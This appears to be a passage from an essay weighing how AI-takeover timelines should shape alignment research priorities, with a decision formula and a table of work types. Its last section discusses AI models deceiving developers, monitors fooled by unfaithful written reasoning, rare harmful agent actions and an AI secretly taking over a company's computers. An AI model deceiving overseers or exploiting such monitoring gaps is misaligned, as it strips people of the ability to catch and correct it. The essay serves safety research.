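A research team still has to choose what to do on Monday. Suppose it can do work that helps only if AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027, or work that helps only if this takes much longer. Let p be the probability of the early date, B the benefit of the first kind of work if the date is early, and C the benefit of the second kind if it is late. The first choice is better when

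p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C/(B + C).

If B is four times C, the team should choose the urgent work when p is above 20 per cent. Mowshowitz disagrees with Lifland and colleagues about whether p is above a half, but on these figures they should all make the same choice. Someone who thinks 2050 is about right might well choose differently.

B should count only the part of the feared disaster that the team's work would prevent, which may be small. It is easy to inflate B by counting the whole disaster. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. If he's right, most technical projects have a low B in that case, while anything that delays superintelligence has a high one. Lifland and colleagues draw this conclusion and call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. A forecast of short timelines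 can therefore be a reason to pursue diplomacy instead of hurried research.

Different kinds of alignment work depend on the date to different degrees.

| Work | If AI takes over AI research in 2027 | If this takes ten years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents and restricting what they can do | Needed now | Still useful |
| Protecting models and training methods from theft | Needed now | Still useful |
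| Preparing a pause or limits on the pace of development | Probably the most valuable | Useful groundwork, but costly to carry out too early |
| Working out in detail how networks reach their answers | Mostly too late | Could make safety much easier to check |
| Training new researchers | Mostly too late | One of the best investments |

The first two rows are the safest choices, because being wrong about the date wastes little of the work. The last two are harder to judge. If AI speeds up AI research, it may also speed up alignment research, and a ten-year project might take two years. But that helps only if researchers can trust the AI doing the work, and Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

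If researchers wrongly assume they have decades, they can't go back and do the urgent work. Wrongly assuming they have a year would lead them to abandon long projects and train fewer students, but they could partly make up for that later. This is a reason to take short forecasts seriously even at fairly low probabilities.

But false alarms also do harm. Governments that hear several times that AGI is coming "next year" will stop listening, perhaps just before the warning is correct, and rules written in a hurry may be bad ones. Researchers can reduce this risk by stating probabilities. If 2027 passes without AGI, a forecast of "a 30 per cent chance by the end of 2027" will lose much less credibility than "AGI 2027", and it justifies nearly as much preparation.

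A field can also divide its work in a way one team can't. The tenth project of any kind usually adds less than the first, so it makes sense for some people to prepare for 2027 and others for 2040, even if everyone agrees on the probabilities.

### Skeptical findings that safety researchers need

Some of the skeptics' experiments matter more for safety than for timelines. For example, McCoy and colleagues found that language models do worse when the correct answer is improbable. The same weakness might affect safe behaviour, though nobody has shown this. If it does, a model that behaves well in ordinary tests may behave worse in unusual situations, such as the first serious attempt by an AI to deceive its developers. Researchers could test this by giving models the same ethical choice in common and uncommon settings.

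Kambhampati's group doubts that a reasoning model's written steps show how it reached its answer. If they don't, a monitor that relies on those steps could approve a harmful action. Safety researchers still need to find out how serious this problem is in the largest models.

Inconsistency matters more as companies run more agents. Suppose an agent takes a seriously harmful action once in 10,000 tasks. A person who gives it ten tasks a day would probably not see this in a year, and might reasonably call the agent safe. A company that gives its agents a million tasks a day would see about 100 such actions daily. To rule out a rate that high, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues' finding that consistency has hardly improved is therefore a safety concern.

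Unreliability might also protect people. Cotra expects weak reliability and judgement to hamper agents badly in a project as large as a wedding, and secretly taking over a company's computers would presumably be harder than that. An AI that makes frequent mistakes is more likely to get caught. But this protection disappears as models become more reliable, which developers are working hard to achieve. It also doesn't prevent harm that takes only one bad action, such as deleting a hospital's records.

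If LeCun is right that another kind of system will replace LLMs, methods that depend on reading a model's written reasoning may stop working, because the JEPA systems he proposes plan with lists of numbers that people can't read. Even if alignment researchers don't accept his dates, they can check now which of their methods would still work on a system that doesn't reason in words.
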